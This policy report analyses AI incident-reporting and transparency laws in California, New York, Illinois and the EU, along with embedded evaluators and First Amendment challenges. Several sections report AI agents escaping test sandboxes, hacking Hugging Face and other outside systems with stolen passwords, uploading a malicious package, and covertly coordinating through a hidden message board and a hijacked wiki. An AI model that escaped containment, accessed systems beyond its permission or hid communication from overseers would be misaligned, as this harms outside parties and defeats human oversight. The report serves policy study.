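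According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since evidence of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research might also show rivals how to speed up their own. The redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

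However, METR is allowed to say that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they don't when a company fails to file an incident report.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine the company within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a warning about a model much less useful, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

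Funding is an unsolved problem. Anthropic is also bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it says that pooled or government money would be better. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, but accounting has legal standards and a regulator that can punish auditors who ignore them.

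### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

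Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs rules about what its staff may share, and a well-meaning researcher could break them. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission.

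### What has made a broken promise costly?

Neither set of commitments includes a penalty, and no company appears to have been fined for the late or missing cards of 2025. The main risk of breaking a promise was embarrassment, which seems to have had some effect on Google. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of their index.

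Embarrassment is better at getting companies to disclose when the promise is specific. The White House commitment to protect model weights did not require companies to publish anything, and most of them published nothing adequate about their protections. When the index team asked developers what they did to prevent theft, eight of 13 gave an adequate answer, and some disclosed their measures for the first time. The two groups of companies were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some companies had disclosed little because nobody had clearly asked them.

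Customers can also push developers to disclose more. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points on the 2025 index, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the model was made. This gives some developers the commercial interest in disclosure that Fung and colleagues thought was needed for a disclosure duty to last. Customers haven't had the same effect on the developers of the most capable models, perhaps because buyers who want the best model have few alternatives.

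The law is beginning to add a stronger deterrent against breaking these promises. Several jurisdictions now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework after an EU code of practice listed it as a serious risk. The agreements with evaluators are contracts, so they are harder to break quietly than a public pledge. But Anthropic and OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and no federal law requires either company to sign another.

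## What do today's AI disclosure laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires much the same. The state laws make several of the companies' earlier promises binding, which may be why they passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

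In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in, but only one of the three state laws was in force at the time, and it did not require the company to tell California.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have extra duties.

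Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no standard for managing these risks and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage them. A company can therefore weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But the state can now fine a company for not following its published framework.

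SB 53 also sets a deadline for system cards, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments did. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A delay like Google's 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now break the law if the model were above the threshold.

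Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

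Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, but only if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on general employment law. Late amendments narrowed the protected group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects these employees when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it might not have helped Korbak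 in his dispute with OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. For example, the act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

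But New York will have a more specialised regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also tell the department who owns them and pay a share of its costs.

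Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits could fix a weakness of the other two laws, which leave the state to judge a company largely by the company's own documents. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

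Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. According to Particle News, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose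 AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

The reporting duty began on August 2, 2025. A year later the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $15 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But The Next Web reported that the unit that uses these powers had 36 people when they took effect. The AI Office says it will continue to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies, and use its formal powers if those discussions fail (The EU AI Act Newsletter).

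A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, most of which the public doesn't see. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined when the code came out, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

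The EU's digital omnibus, a 2026 package to simplify its technology laws, kept these duties on schedule but postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Those rules were due in August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73, the incident reporting rule for high-risk systems, will cover few systems until then. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only article 73. Developers of general-purpose models, whose duty already applies, must therefore work out for themselves what many of the terms mean for them.

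| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Much the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the code, some safety summaries |
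| What goes to government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; ownership details | Incident reports | Incident reports; technical documents; under the code, framework and model reports |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law |
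| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who work on serious risks | No special protection | Protection and internal reporting channels | EU whistleblower law applies |
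| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them and stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face's servers. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for information that would help them pass it.

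SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm. Losing control of a model or having an outsider gain access to its weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the break-in caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. The break-in arguably met this definition. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so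 the exception for tests may not apply. But secretly using a message board is not clearly deception, and an agent that hacks its way out of a hacking test might only be taking its assigned task too far. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. They would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but their definitions are so close to California's that the incident probably wouldn't have been reportable under them either.

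The EU's definition is broader, but the break-in doesn't clearly meet it either. The best arguments that it was reportable are probably that it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or that it exposed personal data in breach of people's rights. The code of practice strengthens the case by setting a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

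Two features of the EU rules could let a similar incident go unreported. First, the code can help interpret the AI Act but cannot add a new kind of incident to it, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that a break-in with little lasting damage doesn't have to be reported. Second, the act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so it would be harder to argue that they cover an escape involving only a model the developer had never released.

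### Anthropic's incidents and the German wiki

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. By September 9 it had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

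Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide what they were doing. If so, the incidents don't meet California's deception test. Nobody appears to have been injured, either. The incidents could count as serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU, depending on how much damage they did.

These cases also show a problem with deadlines that run from discovery. Anthropic found out what its models had done because it reviewed its old tests. A company that never did so would have had no deadline to meet. As with Ford's crashes, a rule with this kind of deadline also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

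OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about this but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. The filing also doesn't establish that the incident was legally "serious", since a cautious company might report a doubtful case. The Commission makes it easier to report such cases by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

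The table gives the most likely answers under each law. Apart from California's decision on Hugging Face, no regulator or court has publicly settled them.

| Incident | California | New York and Illinois, had they been in force | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | No | Probably not | Probably, to the AI Office; five days under the code |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, to the AI Office; five days under the code |
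| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | Only if they deceived OpenAI and showed a greater risk of catastrophe | Same test as California | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it |

### Why the definition is so narrow

Lawmakers in California and New York had earlier approved wider definitions. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, or when important safety controls failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed almost the same wording in June 2025, before the governor's amendments replaced it. Under either version, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

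Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, says Newsom should have accepted the original. But SB 1047 also contained much more controversial rules, including one that required developers to be able to shut down their models, so the veto was not simply a decision against incident reports. There is also a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and an office that received a report every time would struggle to find the important ones. A broad duty might also discourage companies from running difficult tests. But these arguments are weak when a test has affected someone outside the company, because a break-in at another business is neither routine nor contained.

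OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after disclosing the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, which would extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

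That would cover Hugging Face and perhaps some of Anthropic's incidents, but probably not the German wiki, since a dormant public website may hold nothing confidential. It would also leave out attacks on the developer's own systems, which could be an early sign that its safeguards are failing. The proposal shows that a company may support a stricter duty after an embarrassing incident, as Coca-Cola did with stock options after Enron. Disclosure had already hurt OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI would gain if its rivals had to disclose too.

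### What California has received so far

The Office of Emergency Services has opened an online portal where the public can also report incidents (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). Nobody outside the government knows how many reports have come in. The law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised and combined figures.

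California may have learned something about OpenAI's agents from the internal risk summaries, since the company was using the agents internally. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and Biden's order had the same weakness.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta's investigation followed a disclosure that SB 53 had not required. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to say nothing about incidents they don't have to report.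 A clear legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because staying silent would then carry legal risk too.

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in autumn 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's support helps the laws because it is usually wary of regulation. But if Pozen is right, that support could weaken once nobody is proposing stricter rules.

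*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose how those safeguards work, and government bodies then check the claims. Singer and colleagues think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state's early decisions, such as how much detail a framework needs and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years.

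The Hugging Face case supports their concern about incidents. Their general approval of the law is harder to assess, because several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the analysis wrong, and the first shows that California is hiring people who know the subject.

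### How the laws can change

All three American laws are statutes, so a governor cannot revoke them by order. To help SB 53 keep up with the technology, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature then decides whether to act.

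The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a definition can burden fairly harmless models if it is too broad and miss dangerous ones if it is too narrow. But the department's yearly review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face break-in. New York's new office can write rules, so it may be able to deal with such problems faster. A later governor who disliked the reports could also use that power to narrow them, much as the Treasury did with company ownership reports.

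New York's office collects fees from developers, which makes it less dependent on the state budget. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the office's reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If several states held copies, the reports would survive even if one government destroyed its own, as FinCEN plans to do with its ownership data.

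Outsiders will notice if California's yearly summary doesn't appear, but they may not learn much from it when it does. Only a few companies train models this large, so the office may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own incident rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then comply with state law by choosing to follow the federal standard, but violates state law if it makes that choice and doesn't follow the standard. This could make even voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in. If the federal standard stops meeting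 the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation, and developers must follow California's rules again. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

This arrangement spares companies from filing the same report twice, and the state duty remains if a later president cancels the federal one. However, the federal standard does not have to require that reports be sent to the state. If developers followed that standard and the federal government did not share the reports, California would have less to put in its yearly summary.

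## Could Congress, the president or the courts undo the state AI laws?

Congress could override the state AI laws with a single statute, but its members haven't agreed on one. The president can't override them alone, although he has ordered federal lawyers to challenge them. Judges could strike down individual requirements as compelled speech. In November 2026 a federal appeals court found large parts of California's climate reporting laws likely unconstitutional on that ground. Its reasoning is the best available guide to which AI requirements are at risk.

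### What the president can do alone

Federal statutes and the rules agencies issue under them override state law, but a president's instructions alone don't. Congress has passed no statute that lets the president cancel state AI laws, so Trump's order of December 11, 2025 relied on officials who might weaken those laws in other ways.

The order instructed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws "inconsistent" with federal policy, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making AI developers report information. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The FCC was to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state standards.

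An FCC standard would be the most direct threat to the reporting duties, but the commission probably lacks the power to issue one. Congress put it in charge of telephone, broadcasting and similar networks, and AI models are not obviously any of these. An agency that has no power to regulate something usually can't stop states from regulating it. After the FCC gave up its authority over how internet providers treat traffic, it tried to stop states from passing their own rules, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that it couldn't.

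The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Trump had told its lawyers to argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The first two arguments look weak against the frontier AI laws. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law makes the commerce argument harder to win, and there are hardly any federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

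The department's first big case was about discrimination. In April 2026 it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a 2024 Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, the only state law that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued, among other things, that the law let companies treat people differently by race or sex to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The frontier AI laws contain nothing that the department could challenge on similar grounds.

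The suit led Colorado to agree not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July, though a new federal proposal still attacked it. The repealed law would have required developers to disclose discrimination risks to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. The federal pressure may not have been decisive, since the governor had signed the law with reservations in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it once.

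In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws.

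### What Congress might put in their place

Some members of Congress first tried to ban state AI rules without offering federal ones in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill. Later proposals would replace the state duties with federal ones, so their effect would depend on how strong the federal duties were and how long they lasted.

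On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

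For the largest developers, this replacement would be about as strong as the state laws, and stronger in places. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, using much the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. Large developers in every state would face audits, which only Illinois now requires. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, so a company couldn't count on escaping them if a friendly administration declined to enforce them, as the Treasury did with company ownership reports.

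But the public would lose some information. The draft would override AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on watermarks in AI-generated content. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that states could no longer require more of developers than Congress did. If the federal definition of an incident turned out to be too narrow, as California's did after the Hugging Face break-in, no state could fix it until the three years ran out.

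The time limit applies to the override, so the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. That is much better for disclosure than the sunset clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which caused the act to lapse when Congress failed to renew it. The same draft would renew that act through fiscal 2035. Pre-emption also would not repeal the state laws, so California could probably resume enforcing SB 53, but it might first have to rehire the people who had read the reports. New York's new office could have lost the fees that fund it.

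The Senate proposal is more ambitious and less definite. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

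The public could end up knowing less about AI models even if officials gained the power to block them, which is far stronger than a duty on companies to write about them. Most of the terms Reuters reported concern what companies must do and what officials may stop. Officials could run the tests in secret, just as the White House has kept its voluntary framework secret. If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating its own duty to publish, publishing safety frameworks and system cards would become voluntary again, possibly permanently, since it isn't clear that this override would expire.

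### After the November elections

Neither proposal has become law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

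Democrats will probably want more from the companies in return for pre-emption, if they accept it at all. Trump can veto a bill he thinks too strict, and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law would need support from both parties. For the next two years, Congress is therefore unlikely to abolish the state duties without replacing them, or to replace them with something much tougher.

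The administration argues for a single standard mainly on grounds of cost. The Justice Department's memo repeats Trump's complaint that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a reasonable worry about AI law in general, but it applies poorly to the frontier laws, because they put most of their duties on a few very large companies and the three states have largely copied one another. A better argument is that federal agencies know more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and that a company in an emergency should have one office to call.

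Carson replies that state lawmakers have been a backstop while Congress stalled. The history of other disclosure duties supports him. A single hostile administration can stop reports across the country if they all go to one federal agency, but opponents have to win three times if three states require much the same reports. States can also roll back their own laws, as New York did when it weakened its greenhouse gas programme and Colorado did when it repealed its AI law. Still, the patchwork argument is weaker for reports than for other rules, because conflicting safety standards could force a company to build different models for different states, whereas an extra report only takes some staff time.

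### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, but courts let governments require food labels and company financial statements. They judge disclosure laws by one of three tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome |
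| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't go much further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, including opinions | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, with no less restrictive way to serve it |

In *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this fact about his services. A company challenging a disclosure law therefore tries to show that the law requires something other than a plain fact, or that the information has little to do with what it sells.

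X, Musk's social media company, successfully challenged a California disclosure law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The law, AB 587, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they handled content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, disagreed about the reports on those categories. The judges reasoned that a company gives an opinion on a contested subject when it says what it counts as hate speech, so they applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part.

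AB 587 didn't require any company to moderate content differently. The legislature had chosen disclosure as the lighter option, but that didn't protect the law in court.

### Why some climate reports survived

In October 2023 California passed two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Ninth Circuit estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

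Business groups sued in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief, Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) argues that both laws compel non-commercial speech and fail strict scrutiny. In August 2025, the trial judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either law. The Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold that November. A divided three-judge panel ruled on both laws on November 9, 2026.

The judges let California collect figures on companies' own emissions, including those from the electricity and heat they buy. They treated the figures as commercial speech because these are facts about a company's operations that matter to investors and lenders. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison with "product warnings in capital markets". The judges also noted that the law doesn't require companies to accept blame for the emissions or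 endorse the state's climate policy.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state then had to show that the reports would have some benefit. The judges accepted California's evidence from studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar mandatory reporting. They also accepted that investors need accurate figures. They rejected a third justification, that the reports would stop companies from misleading the public about their climate record, because California had not shown that companies routinely did so (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)). They did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

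SB 253 also requires companies to report, from 2027, the emissions of their suppliers, customers and others in their supply chain. The judges thought this was too far removed from a company's own business to count as commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect the figures from other firms or use industry averages. In their view, neither method was accurate enough to justify forcing companies to speak when California could make its own estimates or encourage voluntary reports. The state had also submitted no evidence that supply-chain reports reduce emissions. Such evidence is hard to provide for any new kind of report, because it usually comes only after some companies have had to file one.

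SB 261 failed for a different reason. A company writing a climate-risk report has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its plans. The majority called this a "speculative and contested policy question". The judges also said California could use less restrictive means, such as regulating emissions directly.

All of this is preliminary because the judges decided only which claims were likely to succeed, and the trial court has yet to rule on the laws themselves. Either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, generally by about November 23, and the case could reach the Supreme Court.

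The most urgent open question is whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without its supply-chain requirement (severability), which the panel left to the trial court. If the judge there decides it can't, California could lose the whole law, including the reports on companies' own emissions that first came due the day after the ruling. The law's timetable favours the state, because the legislature planned for a year in which companies reported only their own emissions.

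### The first suit over AI disclosure

The same court is now considering an AI law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted material and when they collected it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

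In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. The judges had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so developers must still comply.

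xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law asks only for a broad description and that xAI has not named one trade secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. It is a fair question to put to California, because almost any fact about a company could help some customer choose.

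The climate ruling should help California, because a summary of training data describes what a developer has already done and concerns a product that people use and pay for. The state would have more trouble defending the question about copyright, because answering it requires something close to a legal conclusion, which a company's opponents could use in court.

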